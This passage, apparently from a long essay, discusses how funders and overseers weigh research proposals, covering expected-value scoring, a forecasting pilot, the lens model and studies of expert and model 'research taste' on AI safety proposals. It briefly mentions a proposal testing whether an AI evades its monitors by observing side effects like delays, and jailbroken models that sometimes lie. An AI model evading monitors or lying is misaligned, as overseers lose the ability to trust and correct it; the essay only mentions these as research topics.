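Franzoni and Stephan's scale of 0 to 100 is linear, so 80 means twice as valuable as 40. Wu and Dworkin preferred a score from 1 to 10 on which each extra point means twice the impact, because a few research projects have far more influence than the rest. They also wanted to leave room at the top of the scale, because ordinary review scores cluster near the favorable end, where one hostile reviewer can lower a proposal's average much more than one enthusiast can raise it.

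If each extra point on a scale doubles the value, the funder has to convert a score to a value, by raising 2 to the power of the score, before multiplying by the probability. Suppose one project has a 10% chance of an outcome that scores 8, and another has a 50% chance of an outcome that scores 5. The riskier project has the higher expected value, 25.6 compared with 16. Multiplying the raw scores by the probabilities would wrongly favor the safer project, 2.5 to 0.8.

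That result depends on the doubling. If each point multiplied the impact by 1.5 instead of 2, the safer project would win again, by about 3.8 to 2.6. A funder who adopts the FAS scale has therefore already judged how much more a great result is worth than a good one. Wu and Dworkin acknowledge that other scales may suit other funders.

The scale also can't represent harm, because its lowest score, labeled "none or negative", converts to a value of 2. Franzoni and Stephan say that research rarely causes outright losses, which may be fair for most of the sciences they had in mind. But debate research could teach AI systems to argue persuasively for false answers, and a funder who takes that possibility seriously needs a scale with negative values.

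### The 2023 pilot

In the fall of 2023, FAS tried the procedure with the forecasting platform Metaculus. Wu's *Predicting Progress* reports that FAS recruited 20 experts to each review one of five proposals for large life-science projects, and 19 finished. FAS and the scientists behind each proposal defined two milestones, one that the scientists were confident of reaching and one more ambitious. The reviewers assumed that the project would receive $50 million over five years. For each milestone, they estimated the probability that the project would reach it before 2031 and predicted the scientific and social impact scores that a panel would give it in 2032.

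On three of the proposals, the averages were as expected for milestones that build on each other. The chance of success fell by about half or more between the first milestone and the second, from 80% to 41% in one case, and the expected impact rose. Reviewers also liked having separate questions about feasibility and impact. One remarked that people usually conflate the two, so a project that seems unlikely to succeed also seems less important. Two-thirds of the reviewers were positive about the process or thought it worth pursuing, leaving aside complaints about the proposals, which were only a few pages long and lacked detail on methods.

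In another proposal, the first milestone was a tool for stimulating and recording neurons in a tiny worm, and the second was a model that could predict how every neuron would respond when researchers stimulated one. FAS had classified the milestones as successive because the model required the tool. But one reviewer gave the model a lower scientific impact score than the tool, apparently because the reviewer was scoring the model alone. With those scores, the milestone formula would deduct points for completing the model. Wu recommends defining each later milestone to include the earlier ones, as in "complete the tool and develop a model".

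Reviewers also found loopholes in several milestones, which would let scientists claim success without achieving the intended result. A loophole makes success more likely but less valuable. Some reviewers didn't know whether to judge the ambitious reading of a milestone or the easy one. Wu concludes that applicants shouldn't write their own milestones without help.

The pilot also repeated the mistaken subtraction, which matters for the one proposal that FAS treated as having independent outcomes. A rough calculation from the reviewers' average scores, converted to values, gives that proposal a value of about 61 with the correct sum and about 34 with the subtraction. The error would have cut its value by nearly half in any comparison with the others.

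Wu's results suggest that busy scientists can fill in the form, but they don't show that it leads to better choices. No control group used an ordinary form, and FAS had no grants to award, so the forecasts for any proposal that went unfunded will never resolve. Bento (2025), in *Bias in Grant Peer Review*, registered a field experiment that adds a comparison. For each of 133 proposals, three reviewers use the standard form, while a fourth first lists outcomes and gives each a value and a likelihood. The total is the plain sum. The experiment can show whether the two forms would lead to different proposals being funded, but not which set would turn out better. The comparison is also imperfect because the last reviewer to join always gets the new form, and late joiners may differ from the others.

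### Two agendas and a break-even value

An example shows when the values matter. Agendas A and B cost the same. Each could produce a near-term outcome, such as a tool that catches errors in current AI systems, and a long-term outcome, such as a reliable way to supervise far more capable ones. The funder values the near-term outcome at 10 points but is unsure whether the long-term one is worth 30 or 100.

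| Agenda | Chance of near-term outcome | Chance of long-term outcome | Total if long-term is worth 30 | Total if long-term is worth 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.05 | 7.5 | 11 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.15 | 6.5 | 17 |

With the same forecasts, agenda A leads at the lower value and B leads at the higher one. A's 0.40 advantage on the near-term outcome is worth 0.40 × 10 = 4 points. B's 0.10 advantage on the long-term outcome is worth 0.10 × v points, where v is the value of that outcome. The two advantages are equal when v is 40, so the order flips there.

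The funder only has to decide whether the long-term outcome is worth more than four times as much as the near-term one. Someone who says five times and someone who says fifty times will both choose B. Safety researchers may well disagree about whether it is worth more than four times as much, and if they do, checking the forecasts more carefully won't resolve the disagreement.

If early tests of B go badly and its chance of achieving the long-term outcome falls from 0.15 to 0.04, A is then ahead on both outcomes, so its total is higher for any positive values. Even if the long-term outcome is worth 1,000 points, A leads by 56 to 42. A funder who trusts these forecasts could accept a recommendation of A without knowing the values of the person or AI system that made it.

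Smaller changes move the break-even point. If B's long-term chance falls only to 0.10, the order flips at 80 points instead of 40. A 10% chance is very hard to tell from a 15% chance when the outcome may be decades away, so people who seem to disagree about values could instead be making slightly different guesses about B's chance.

### Whether a forecast can be free of values

The example assumes that one set of numbers contains only beliefs about the world and the other only views about what matters. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner gave a reason to doubt that scientists can separate the two. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal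 poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists can report probabilities instead of accepting or rejecting hypotheses, and let other people decide what to do. This is useful because one hypothesis can matter to many decisions, and a single verdict of "accepted" or "rejected" may not suit them all. For example, if there is a 70% chance that honest debaters tend to win, a student might reasonably choose debate as a thesis topic, but a company would be reckless to rely on debate alone to supervise a dangerous system.

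Conditional forecasts follow Jeffrey's advice. But Rudner had already argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 70% accepts the hypothesis that the probability is 70%. A defender of Jeffrey can answer that having a credence is different from accepting a claim about it. Yet forecasters must decide which studies to trust and when to stop looking for evidence, and the stakes may influence those decisions. A forecaster who fears an outcome may also exaggerate its probability.

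Jeffrey's best defense here is that scoring can expose such distortions. If a worried forecaster gives 30% to events that happen only 10% of the time, the record will show it once enough similar forecasts resolve. Rudner's argument is stronger when someone has to resolve the forecast. Whoever does so must accept or reject the claim that debate raised accuracy by ten points, using evidence from a limited number of judges and questions. Someone who fears false confidence in debate will want a larger study than someone who fears abandoning it too soon. The funder can't avoid setting a standard of proof, but if it sets one in advance, forecasters at least know what they are predicting.

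### Choosing which outcomes to list

Values also affect the choice of outcomes, which comes before any forecast. In the example, A leads B by 7.5 to 6.5 when the long-term outcome is worth 30. Suppose a colleague points out that a clear negative result would save other researchers time, and everyone agrees that this is worth 5 points. If A has a 20% chance of producing one and B has a 50% chance, the totals become 8.5 for A and 9 for B, so B now leads even though the original forecasts and values haven't changed.

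Wu and Dworkin recognized that failed research can be valuable, but left that value out of the pilot to save reviewers work. The reason is sensible, but the omission favors projects whose value lies in succeeding. They suggest that applicants, reviewers or the funder's staff could list the possible outcomes. Each group will notice different ones, and applicants also have a stake in which ones are listed.

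The best reply is to let people with different values add outcomes. A funder who considers an outcome worthless can give it a value of zero, so the only drawback of a long list is the extra work for forecasters. Two funders can then share one set of forecasts and apply their own values. This helps to include outcomes that someone left out because they didn't care about them, but it can't help with outcomes that nobody imagined.

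Even with a longer list of outcomes, the values themselves can contain forecasts. A ten-point gain in judges' accuracy has little worth for its own sake, so someone who values it at 30 points is mostly predicting that it will lead to better supervision of AI systems. Wherever possible, the funder should write that prediction out as a later milestone with its own probability. The milestones have to stop somewhere, though, and the value of the last one will usually still include some unwritten beliefs about what comes next.

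### Forecasting other people's values

The FAS pilot turned the values into forecasts as well. Reviewers had to predict the average impact score that a panel of experts would give a milestone in 2032, rather than say how much they thought it would matter. A reviewer who cares little about neuroscience should therefore still predict a high score for a neuroscience milestone if the panel is likely to be impressed.

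FAS could in principle score these answers, but they are predictions of other people's values. The calculation leaves out the funder's own values unless the panel shares them. One reviewer complained that the form had no question about whether the project should happen or was worth the opportunity cost. Wu answers that comparing the totals for all the proposals would settle this, but it would do so only for a funder content to use the panel's values. The panel would also have to make its own predictions, because its instructions covered expected long-term impact as well as effects visible by 2032, and nobody planned to check those predictions.

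An advantage of this arrangement is that a panel that has seen the results is better informed than a reviewer who has seen only a proposal. A funder can also choose the panelists and tell them what to value. A funder with firm views can ask the panel only for facts, such as how many research groups use the new method, and then apply its own values. *Causal Impact of Content-Aligned Expertise on Grant Peer-Review Predictive Performance* (Franzoni, 2025) describes a registered trial that uses facts of this kind, comparing reviewers' predictions with later publications, citations, and mentions in the press and in policy documents. Counting citations doesn't require taste, but someone still has to decide what a citation is worth.

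Franzoni's trial randomly assigns reviewers to proposals close to their own research or further from it. Franzoni and Stanaj (2026) note in *Causal impact of content expertise on predictions of biomedical research outcomes* that earlier forecasting studies generally found little or no benefit from expertise in the topic. If the same is true of biomedical research, funders will have another reason to separate estimating probabilities from setting values. They could ask the best forecasters to estimate the probabilities and leave the values to people with a claim to set them, such as donors, patients or the public.

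### Weighing promise without a formula

Duerr and Fischer rely on skilled judgment rather than adding up values. They consider an idea promising if it is likely to develop virtues such as accuracy, explanatory power, simplicity, and fit with the rest of science. The evaluator ranks these virtues and compares the ranking with examples of excellent science and with a wider view of what science is for. If the ranking implies that a celebrated theory was never worth pursuing, the evaluator may change the ranking or reconsider the theory, and keeps adjusting until the ranking, the examples, and the wider view fit together.

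They don't think this process yields a formula, because a ranking has gaps and the virtues are ambiguous. Copernicus's model of the solar system gave a simpler account of the planets' general motions than the Earth-centered one, but it was about as complicated to use for exact predictions. Evaluators can also weigh the same virtue differently. Einstein and Bohr agreed that quantum mechanics predicted results accurately, but Einstein thought it fitted badly with the rest of physics, and Bohr disagreed. Competent, honest evaluators may therefore reach different verdicts on an agenda without being irrational.

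A defender of expected utility can agree with much of this. People have to use judgment to supply every probability and value in the sum, but rough ones are often enough. To choose between A and B, a person only has to judge whether one outcome matters more than four times as much as another, and can do that without believing that anything is worth exactly 40 points.

Numbers also make it easier to meet Duerr and Fischer's own demand for consistency. Suppose an evaluator's verdict on one pair of past agendas makes sense only if the long-term outcome is worth less than ten times as much as the near-term one, and their verdict on another pair makes sense only if it is worth more than fifteen times as much. Either one verdict is wrong or the evaluator cared about something that isn't on the list. Both possibilities would be hard to spot if the evaluator had instead justified each verdict in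 a well-written paragraph.

The worry about false precision is harder to answer. Stirling (2023) raised it against Franzoni and Stephan in *Against misleading technocratic precision in research evaluation and wider policy*, though they had already set limits on their method. Franzoni and Stephan compare two proposals, each given a 20% chance of success. One uses a known method that has worked in about a fifth of past cases, while the other is so new that the reviewer is guessing. If the outcomes are valued equally, both proposals get the same total, but most people would prefer the one with the track record. Franzoni and Stephan want reviewers to say how much they know before they score anything, and would handle proposals separately when even a qualified reviewer can only guess.

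If the value of success is clear but its probability is not, they suggest paying for a first step and deciding on the rest later. IceCube began this way in 1988, with $50,000 to study the optical quality of polar ice, and received its first funding as a full project in 2000. A funder who can only guess at agenda B's long-term chance could also start with a small study. If the study showed whether the chance was closer to 0.15 or 0.04, the funder would know whether they needed to settle the argument about values.

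## Measuring what the forecasts and values leave out

A researcher may still prefer debate to a rival agenda even when the two come out equal on the researcher's forecasts and values. That remaining preference could be the best part of the judgment if it reflects insight from watching dozens of projects succeed and fail, or the worst part if it comes from only skimming the rival's proposal.

### Four things the remainder can contain

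The researcher may value an outcome that is missing from the list, such as debate work training students in a skill the field needs. The overseer can test for this by asking whether the researcher would still prefer debate if it trained no students, or if the rival were ten points more likely to produce a safeguard. The answers put a value on the missing outcome, much as the choice between agendas A and B depended on whether one outcome was worth more than 40 points. People sometimes invent a reason when asked for one, so the overseer should also check whether the new value predicts the researcher's choices between other agendas.

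The remainder may also contain a prediction that the researcher can't put into words. For example, the researcher may be reacting to a resemblance between the rival's plan and earlier projects that ran into trouble. More questions won't uncover such a prediction, but the overseer can test for it by recording the remainder for many projects and checking whether the ones the researcher liked more than the numbers justified also turned out better than forecast.

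The researcher may also just like a certain style of work. Some people enjoy theorems and others enjoy large experiments, and it is easy to mistake enjoyment for insight. To test for this, the overseer can prepare two versions of a proposal with the same aims, methods, budget and team, one written in mathematical language and the other in engineering language, and randomly assign half the judges to each. If the mathematical version scores six points higher on average, the difference is due to style. There can be a good reason for such a preference, since people may work harder on what they enjoy, but in that case the forecasts should include the extra effort.

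Some of the remainder will be error. People misread proposals, get tired, and compare each proposal with whatever they read just before it. Repeating the judgments a few weeks later, with the proposals reordered and the old scores hidden, can test for this. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) cites an average correlation of 0.78 between professionals' first and second judgments of the same cases. If the errors on the two occasions are independent, about 22% of the variation in such judgments is error, which no list of forecasts and values could reproduce.

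Repeating the judgment is a sensible first step, because a preference that disappears on a second reading needs no explanation. But repetition reveals only errors that vary between readings. A researcher with a false belief about debate will make the same mistake each time until results or a better-informed colleague expose it.

### Trained intuition or different weights

Writers disagree about which of these things taste mostly is. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, describes research taste as the intuitions and judgment that guide open-ended decisions throughout a project, and compares acquiring it to training a neural network. A beginner's intuitions start out poor and improve as the beginner sees how research turns out. A researcher can get the result of an experiment within hours, but may need months to learn whether a project was a good idea. Nanda therefore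 advises researchers to write down predictions, review them later, and guess a mentor's advice before hearing it.

In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977), the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn listed five criteria that scientists share when they choose between theories: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Scientists can still disagree about what a criterion requires in a particular case and how much each one should count. Two scientists equally committed to all five may therefore choose different theories without either making a mistake. Kuhn thought this variety was useful because if everyone in a field applied the same rule, they would all work on the same theory at the same time.

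If taste is trained intuition, the remainder consists largely of unwritten forecasts. It should predict results, and experienced researchers should come to agree as results accumulate. If taste is a matter of how researchers weigh different considerations, two researchers could agree on every forecast and still rank agendas differently, and no result would resolve their disagreement.

Both could be partly right, and Nanda's advice suggests how the two get mixed. Because outcomes are scarce, Nanda considers a mentor perhaps the best way to learn faster. But a student who learns to predict a mentor's verdicts picks up the mentor's priorities and favorite methods as well as their forecasts. The student's intuition is then trained partly on outcomes and partly on someone else's taste, and the student won't feel the difference. Nanda also warns that people usually become confident in their intuitions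 well before those intuitions are correct.

### How much of a rating the parts reproduce

An overseer can measure the size of the remainder before finding out what is in it. One judge gives many proposals an overall rating from 0 to 100, and in a separate session gives forecasts and outcome values for each. Multiplying each probability by its value gives the parts of the split. A regression then finds the weights that reproduce the overall ratings most closely:

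overall rating = a + b₁ × part 1 + b₂ × part 2 + ... + remainder

If the weighted parts account for 49% of the variation in the ratings, 51% remains. Repeating the judgments shows how much of that remainder is noise. If noise makes up 22% of the total variation, 29% is left for stable priorities, hunches, preferences for a style and consistent mistakes.

Judges who write the parts in an earlier session may adjust their overall rating to match them, which would make the split look better than it is. A regression with five parts and ten proposals will fit well by chance, so the overseer needs several dozen proposals and should set some aside to check the weights.

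It also helps to do the calculation twice, once with the judge's stated values and once with weights fitted by the regression. If the stated values account for 30% of the variation and the fitted weights for 49%, the judge is using the listed outcomes but weighing them differently from what they said. The overseer should then go back and ask about trade-offs before calling the difference taste.

NIH grant reviews provide similar data on a very large scale. Reviewers score five criteria: significance, investigators, innovation, approach (the methods) and environment (the institution). *How Criterion Scores Predict the Overall Impact Score and Funding Outcomes* (Eblen, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) analyzed 123,707 applications from 2010 to 2013. For the 71,651 that review panels discussed, the five criterion scores explained 74.8% of the variation in overall scores. An earlier study had found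 77.7%. Adding facts about the applicant and the application, such as career stage and type of institution, raised the figure by only about one percentage point.

The weights were far from equal. When reviewers rated the approach one point better, the overall score, which runs from 10 to 90, tended to be 7.6 points better. The corresponding improvements were 3.4 points for significance, 1.4 for innovation and 1.0 for investigators. A better environment score was associated with a very slightly worse overall score. Applications that did well on both approach and significance had better overall scores than the two weights together would predict. One would expect this if reviewers were roughly multiplying the chance of success by the value of success, though Eblen and colleagues don't interpret it that way.

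These data don't establish that a split captures three-quarters of a promise judgment. Eblen and colleagues averaged the scores of several reviewers, which canceled out much of each person's taste before the analysis. NIH also asks reviewers who change their overall score after a discussion to update their criterion scores for consistency, which brings the two closer together. Other features of the data lower the explained share. For example, the whole panel votes on the overall score but only the assigned reviewers, usually three, give criterion scores, so some of the unexplained quarter comes from differences between these groups.

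The larger problem is that the criteria are not forecasts. A score for "approach" rates how good the methods are, and a reviewer's taste can affect that rating as easily as it can affect the overall score. Forecasts of defined outcomes would probably reproduce less of the overall score.

Erosheva, Grant and colleagues (2020), in *NIH peer review*, studied the scores that individual reviewers gave before any discussion. NIH tells reviewers to weigh the criteria as they see fit, much as Kuhn thought scientists do anyway, and the researchers suspected that reviewers might combine their criterion scores in a way that put Black applicants at a disadvantage. They found that almost none of the racial gap arose at that step, because the criterion scores already accounted for all of it. Whatever caused the gap had already affected the criterion scores, so an overseer who looked for bias only in the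 remainder would have found almost none.

### Whether the remainder predicts results

Psychologists who study judgment have an equation for the question that separates Nanda's account from Kuhn's. It belongs to the lens model, in which a judge sees an outcome only indirectly, through a set of cues. Doctors see a biopsy slide, for example, and have to judge how long the patient will live. Here the cues are the written parts of the split. As *Brunswik’s fundamental principle explained* (2026) sets out, the standard version fits two regressions to the same cues, one predicting the outcome and the other predicting the judge's rating. The equation joins them:

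r = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

- **r** is the correlation between the judge's overall ratings and the outcomes.
- **Rₑ** is the correlation between the outcomes and the weighted sum of the parts that best predicts them. It measures how predictable the outcomes are from the parts.
- **Rₛ** is the correlation between the ratings and the weighted sum of the parts that best reproduces them. Its square is the share of variation that the split captures.
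- **G** is the correlation between those two weighted sums. It is 1 if the judge weighs the parts in the way that best predicts outcomes.
- **C** is the correlation between what the parts leave unexplained in the ratings and what they leave unexplained in the outcomes.

The equation follows from how regression works. Each rating is a weighted sum of the parts plus a leftover, and so is each outcome. Regression sets the weights so that the leftovers are uncorrelated with the parts. Ratings and outcomes can therefore be related only through the two weighted sums or the two leftovers. If ratings and outcomes both have a standard deviation of 1, the sums have standard deviations of Rₛ and Rₑ, and the leftovers have standard deviations equal to the two square roots. Multiplying each correlation by its pair of standard deviations and adding the two products gives r.

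Suppose an overseer has a researcher's ratings of 60 finished projects and finds that G is 0.9, Rₑ is 0.6, Rₛ is 0.7 and C is 0.3. Then:

r = 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.80 × 0.71 = 0.38 + 0.17 = 0.55

The remainder supplies 0.17 of the researcher's 0.55 correlation, or nearly a third. If the remainder were only noise or style, C would be zero and the correlation would be 0.38. C therefore indicates whether taste contains unspoken forecasts.

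With 60 projects, an estimate of 0.3 for C is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.5. Estimating it to within 0.1 would take several hundred projects with comparable outcomes. A young field doesn't have that many, and only funded projects have outcomes.

If the outcome is a later panel's opinion of the work, C may be positive only because the judge and the panel like the same kind of paper. A factual outcome, such as whether other groups could repeat the result, avoids this problem. Even then, a positive C doesn't prove that the judge's knowledge can't be put into words. The judge may have noticed something ordinary, such as a weak team, that nobody thought to include in the forecasts.

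Measured values of C are usually small. Kaufmann and colleagues cite an average of 0.08 from earlier research and leave the term out of their own analysis. These low values are evidence against large amounts of hidden insight in general, but weaker evidence about research taste. The studies they reviewed covered tasks such as predicting bankruptcies, hail and students' grades, and in many of them the judges saw little more than a profile listing the cues. A researcher who has spent an hour with a proposal and knows the people behind it has far more information.

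The equation also doesn't show how people think. *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* criticizes the regression approach for modeling how well judges perform while neglecting how they reach their judgments. A high Rₛ shows that a weighted sum can closely match the researcher's judgments, but the researcher may not have made them by weighing anything.

### Formulas that replace the judge

If a weighted sum can imitate a judge, it can also replace one. A formula applies the same weights every time, so Rₛ becomes 1, the second half of the equation disappears, and the correlation with outcomes is G × Rₑ. In the example that is 0.54, compared with the researcher's own 0.55. The two are close because removing the researcher's hunches lowers the correlation about as much as removing the noise raises it. If C were 0.08, the researcher's correlation would be only 0.42, well below the formula's.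 The two would be equal at a C of about 0.28.

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) worked out the conditions under which a model of a judge predicts better than the judge, and tested them on clinical psychologists making diagnoses from a personality test. The formulas usually did slightly better than the psychologists they modeled. The averages in Kaufmann and colleagues' review of 49 judgment tasks from 31 studies also favor formulas. Judges' correlation with outcomes averaged 0.39, while multiplying the average G by the average Rₑ gives about 0.46 for formulas. Experts did no better than students overall. In one of the studies, three pathologists rated the severity of cancer from 193 biopsy slides, and their ratings did not correlate with how long the patients lived.

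The formula doesn't even need good weights. In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, Dawes (1972) reported that formulas with random weights outperformed real judges, as long as each weight had the right sign. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) argued that giving every cue the same weight also beats expert intuition. Cues that all point in the same direction tend to produce similar rankings under most sets of weights. Dawes still thought people were indispensable because someone has to know which cues matter, and people are good at choosing cues even though they are bad at combining them.

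This result favors the split over the unsplit judgment, at least where many similar cases with known outcomes exist. But alignment agendas are few and unlike one another, and their most important outcomes may be decades away. A standard exception also comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, whose work began this line of research. A formula may correctly predict that a man goes to the cinema every week, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should overrule it. Similarly, an overseer should listen to someone who mentions that debate's lead researcher resigned yesterday.

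An overseer can keep the remainder but give it less weight, as a middle course between trusting the judge and replacing the judge. In the example, the formula's correlation with outcomes is 0.54 and the remainder's is 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.24. Because the two are uncorrelated, the best combination has a correlation of √(0.54² + 0.24²), or 0.59, which is better than either the formula or the researcher. This combination gives the remainder a little under half the weight that the researcher gave it.

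None of this guards against a judge who is consistently wrong. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* describes a study in which Hughes asked experts to rate 500 ears of corn. The experts largely agreed with one another, and a formula imitated their ratings closely, but the formula had only a small correlation with the corn's actual yield. The formula showed that the experts were paying too much attention to the length of the ear, a mistake that checking them only against one another would not have revealed.

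### TASTE: a test of judgments about AI safety proposals

In August 2026, Anthropic published *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a study of expert taste in AI safety. It examined whether AI models could predict which of two research proposals an experienced safety researcher would prefer. To do this, it first had to find out whether experienced researchers prefer the same proposals.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 short proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Most of the questions were reconstructed from real proposals by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere. One proposal would test whether an AI system gets better at evading its monitors if it can observe side effects of the monitoring, such as delays. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of a full-time safety researcher).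 For each set of three proposals, four of the researchers scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before the discussion, researchers from different pairs preferred the same proposal 53% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. Agreement rose to 68% for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after the discussion, though this figure comes from only about 60 comparisons. Neither discussion nor confidence was enough alone, since agreement was 49% for all preferences after the discussion and 59% for strongly confident preferences before it. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave 57%, so Baig and colleagues think that talking added something that the separate scores lacked.

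For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that a single researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs made from 50 proposals. They estimate that another experienced researcher would choose the same proposal 77% of the time. Often no other researcher had rated both proposals in a pair, so they drew one score for each proposal from people who hadn't discussed it with the first researcher. On the 50 pairs where one such person had rated both proposals, they found 83% agreement. Without the four proposals that appear most often, the 77% estimate drops to about 70%.

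The 77% therefore describes cases that Baig and colleagues selected for being clear, while the 53% describes ordinary ones. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 correct answers. Baig and colleagues call the 77% accuracy, but it measures agreement, because nobody carried out the projects. The researchers who supplied the answers could in principle resemble the corn judges.

The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 60% at its highest reasoning setting and 48% at its lowest. The others ranged from 41% to 59%, and none was clearly better than guessing. Showing models examples of the researchers' past scores helped some and hurt others. Models given examples often relied on crude rules about which techniques a particular researcher seemed to like. One model's explanation, for instance, described a researcher as marking down proposals that depended heavily on artificial data.

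Some tests of what a remainder contains work well on models, because models don't remember their earlier answers. When Baig and colleagues asked Qwen3.7-Max the same question again, its stated probability moved by 16 percentage points on average, and swapping the order of the proposals moved it by 25. Fable 5's probability moved by about four points in either case. Across all the models, those more sensitive to order tended to be less accurate.

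Changing one thing at a time also revealed an unstated priority. The instructions told both people and models to ignore how well a proposal answered the research question, but the models still favored proposals that answered it well. On the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question, Fable 5 was right 31% of the time when the question was included and 47% when it was left out. On pairs with different questions, where this tendency mattered less, it was right 69% of the time with the questions included.

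### What the researchers disagreed about

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions, had Fable 5 summarize the disagreements, and sorted 129 of them by their main cause:

| Main cause of the disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different empirical expectations, such as how well a technique would generalize | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| Other reasons, unclassified | about 19% |
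| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know about earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |

Taste caused 21% of the disagreements if only those about weights count as taste, and would account for 40% if all the unclassified ones were taste too. The other 60% came from things that evidence, closer reading or clearer writing could in principle settle. The largest single cause was the kind of expectation that a forecast can express, which is encouraging for anyone trying to separate forecasts from taste.

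The categories overlap, so the percentages are imprecise. "Tractability" means how feasible a project is, so two researchers who rate it differently may be making different forecasts, and the 21% could be too high. Fable 5 did all the classifying and gave each disagreement only one main cause, though many have several. In one discussion, a researcher favored a simple first step: checking whether jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safety training, leave traces in its behavior. The other researcher found the idea unoriginal and preferred a different proposal, partly because earlier research suggested that jailbroken models sometimes lie. Their dispute, which they left unresolved, involved both how much novelty matters and a belief about the facts, but Fable 5 had to choose one as the main cause. Another model, or a person, might have classified the cases differently.

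Even perfect percentages would not show how much of a judgment is taste, because shared taste causes no disagreement. Two reviewers' scores might depend 70% on a liking for elegant experiments, 20% on forecasts and 10% on how carefully they happened to read. If they have the same liking and make the same forecasts, all their disagreements will come from careless reading. A table of the causes of disagreement would put taste at zero, although it makes up most of each score. The ten researchers in TASTE came from two overlapping communities and had read the same scoring guide, so they may well have shared much of their taste.

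To measure how much of the researchers' judgments reflected taste, Baig and colleagues would have needed to collect each researcher's forecasts of defined outcomes and regress the overall scores on them. They did collect separate scores for each proposal's general direction and its methods, but these are evaluations, like NIH's criterion scores, rather than forecasts.

### What the models' own preferences follow

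Baig and colleagues tried a small version of this analysis on five models. They asked each model which proposal in a pair was more important, which was more tractable and which was more novel, then compared those answers with the model's overall preferences and with the researchers'. Each range below covers the five models, and a correlation near zero means no relationship.

| Model's rating of | Correlation with the model's own preference | Correlation with the researchers' preference |
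|---|---|---|
| Importance | 0.56 to 0.83 | 0.07 to 0.23 |
| Tractability | −0.44 to −0.28 | −0.42 to −0.29 |
| Novelty | −0.22 to 0.12 | 0.36 to 0.51 |

TASTE gives the tractability correlations as roughly −0.2 in its text, but its chart shows the larger values used here. With only 92 overlapping pairs, any of these numbers could easily be off by 0.2.

The models tended to choose proposals they rated as important, but these ratings were a poor predictor of the researchers' choices. The researchers tended to choose proposals that the models rated as novel, while the models' own choices had almost nothing to do with novelty. Both tended to choose proposals that the models rated as harder to carry out, perhaps because ambitious projects are usually harder. All the ratings came from models, and the researchers may have had better ideas about what was important, so these results don't show that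 the researchers cared more about novelty than importance.

The pattern suggests a simple formula like those Dawes proposed. Choosing whichever proposal a model rates as more novel might match the researchers' judgments better than asking the model for its verdict. Someone would have to test this on new pairs, since the rule comes from the answers to the old ones.

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, look for taste in models without treating human preferences as correct. They used 19 recent machine-learning papers to build 80 choices between two next steps, one that a paper's authors had recommended and one from a similar paper. A model reworded all the options into a standard form to remove differences in style that might reveal the answer. Eight models then made every choice twice, once with the options in each order.

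Asking twice distinguishes a preference from a random choice. A model that picked at random would choose the authors' option both times in 25% of cases, the borrowed option both times in another 25%, and change its answer in the other 50%. The models tested chose the authors' option both times in 45.0% to 67.5% of cases and changed their answer in 12.5% to 28.7%. In the remaining 15.0% to 36.2%, they chose the borrowed option both times, which Trehan and Chopra call stable divergence.

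These divergences don't look like noise. The models diverged 169 times, on 45 of the 80 choices, and on 24 of those, at least four models diverged. Between 67% and 81% of the divergences persisted when Trehan and Chopra changed the wording of the instructions or left out the research goal. When they asked seven of the models to predict what the authors would choose, 73% of the divergences remained. In only 7% did the model switch to the authors' option, and in the other 20% its choice came to depend on the order of the options.

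When an author suggested improving a method or putting it to practical use, models often preferred testing whether it worked at a larger scale or in new settings. Trehan and Chopra didn't adjust for how often each kind of choice was offered, so they don't claim that the models have a general preference for such work. People were also divided. In a small pilot, ten participants picked the authors' option in 61% of their 95 answers.

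A stable divergence rules out random error, but not the other three explanations for a remainder. In one case, two models had different priorities. A paper on an efficient training method proposed building it into existing software. Gemini 3 Pro agreed, because this would make the method useful in practice, while GPT-5.2 Pro called that engineering and preferred to test whether the method worked more generally. In another case, two models disagreed about a fact, whether a system that generated research ideas could also run them well enough. The system could run over 90% of its ideas, but training had not improved its best ones. Claude Opus 4.5 concluded that running ideas was a solved problem and chose to work on the training. GPT-OSS 120B thought the system was failing on the complex ideas that mattered most and chose to fix that, as the paper proposed.

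Models' explanations don't always reflect what drove their choices, and Trehan and Chopra didn't assess those explanations. An overseer could find out more by asking Opus 4.5 and GPT-OSS 120B to forecast how likely the best result is to improve if the team spends six months improving how the system runs complex ideas. If one model answers 20% and the other 70%, an experiment can show which was closer. If they give the same answer but still choose differently, the overseer should ask about trade-offs.

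## How well models forecast research results and choose between projects

An experiment could settle the disagreement between Opus 4.5 and GPT-OSS 120B, but one result would be weak evidence about which model generally forecasts better. Researchers have therefore tested models on hundreds or thousands of results. Some also had models choose which experiments to run, which allows a comparison between skill at forecasting and skill at choosing experiments.

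### Predicting which of two ideas scores higher

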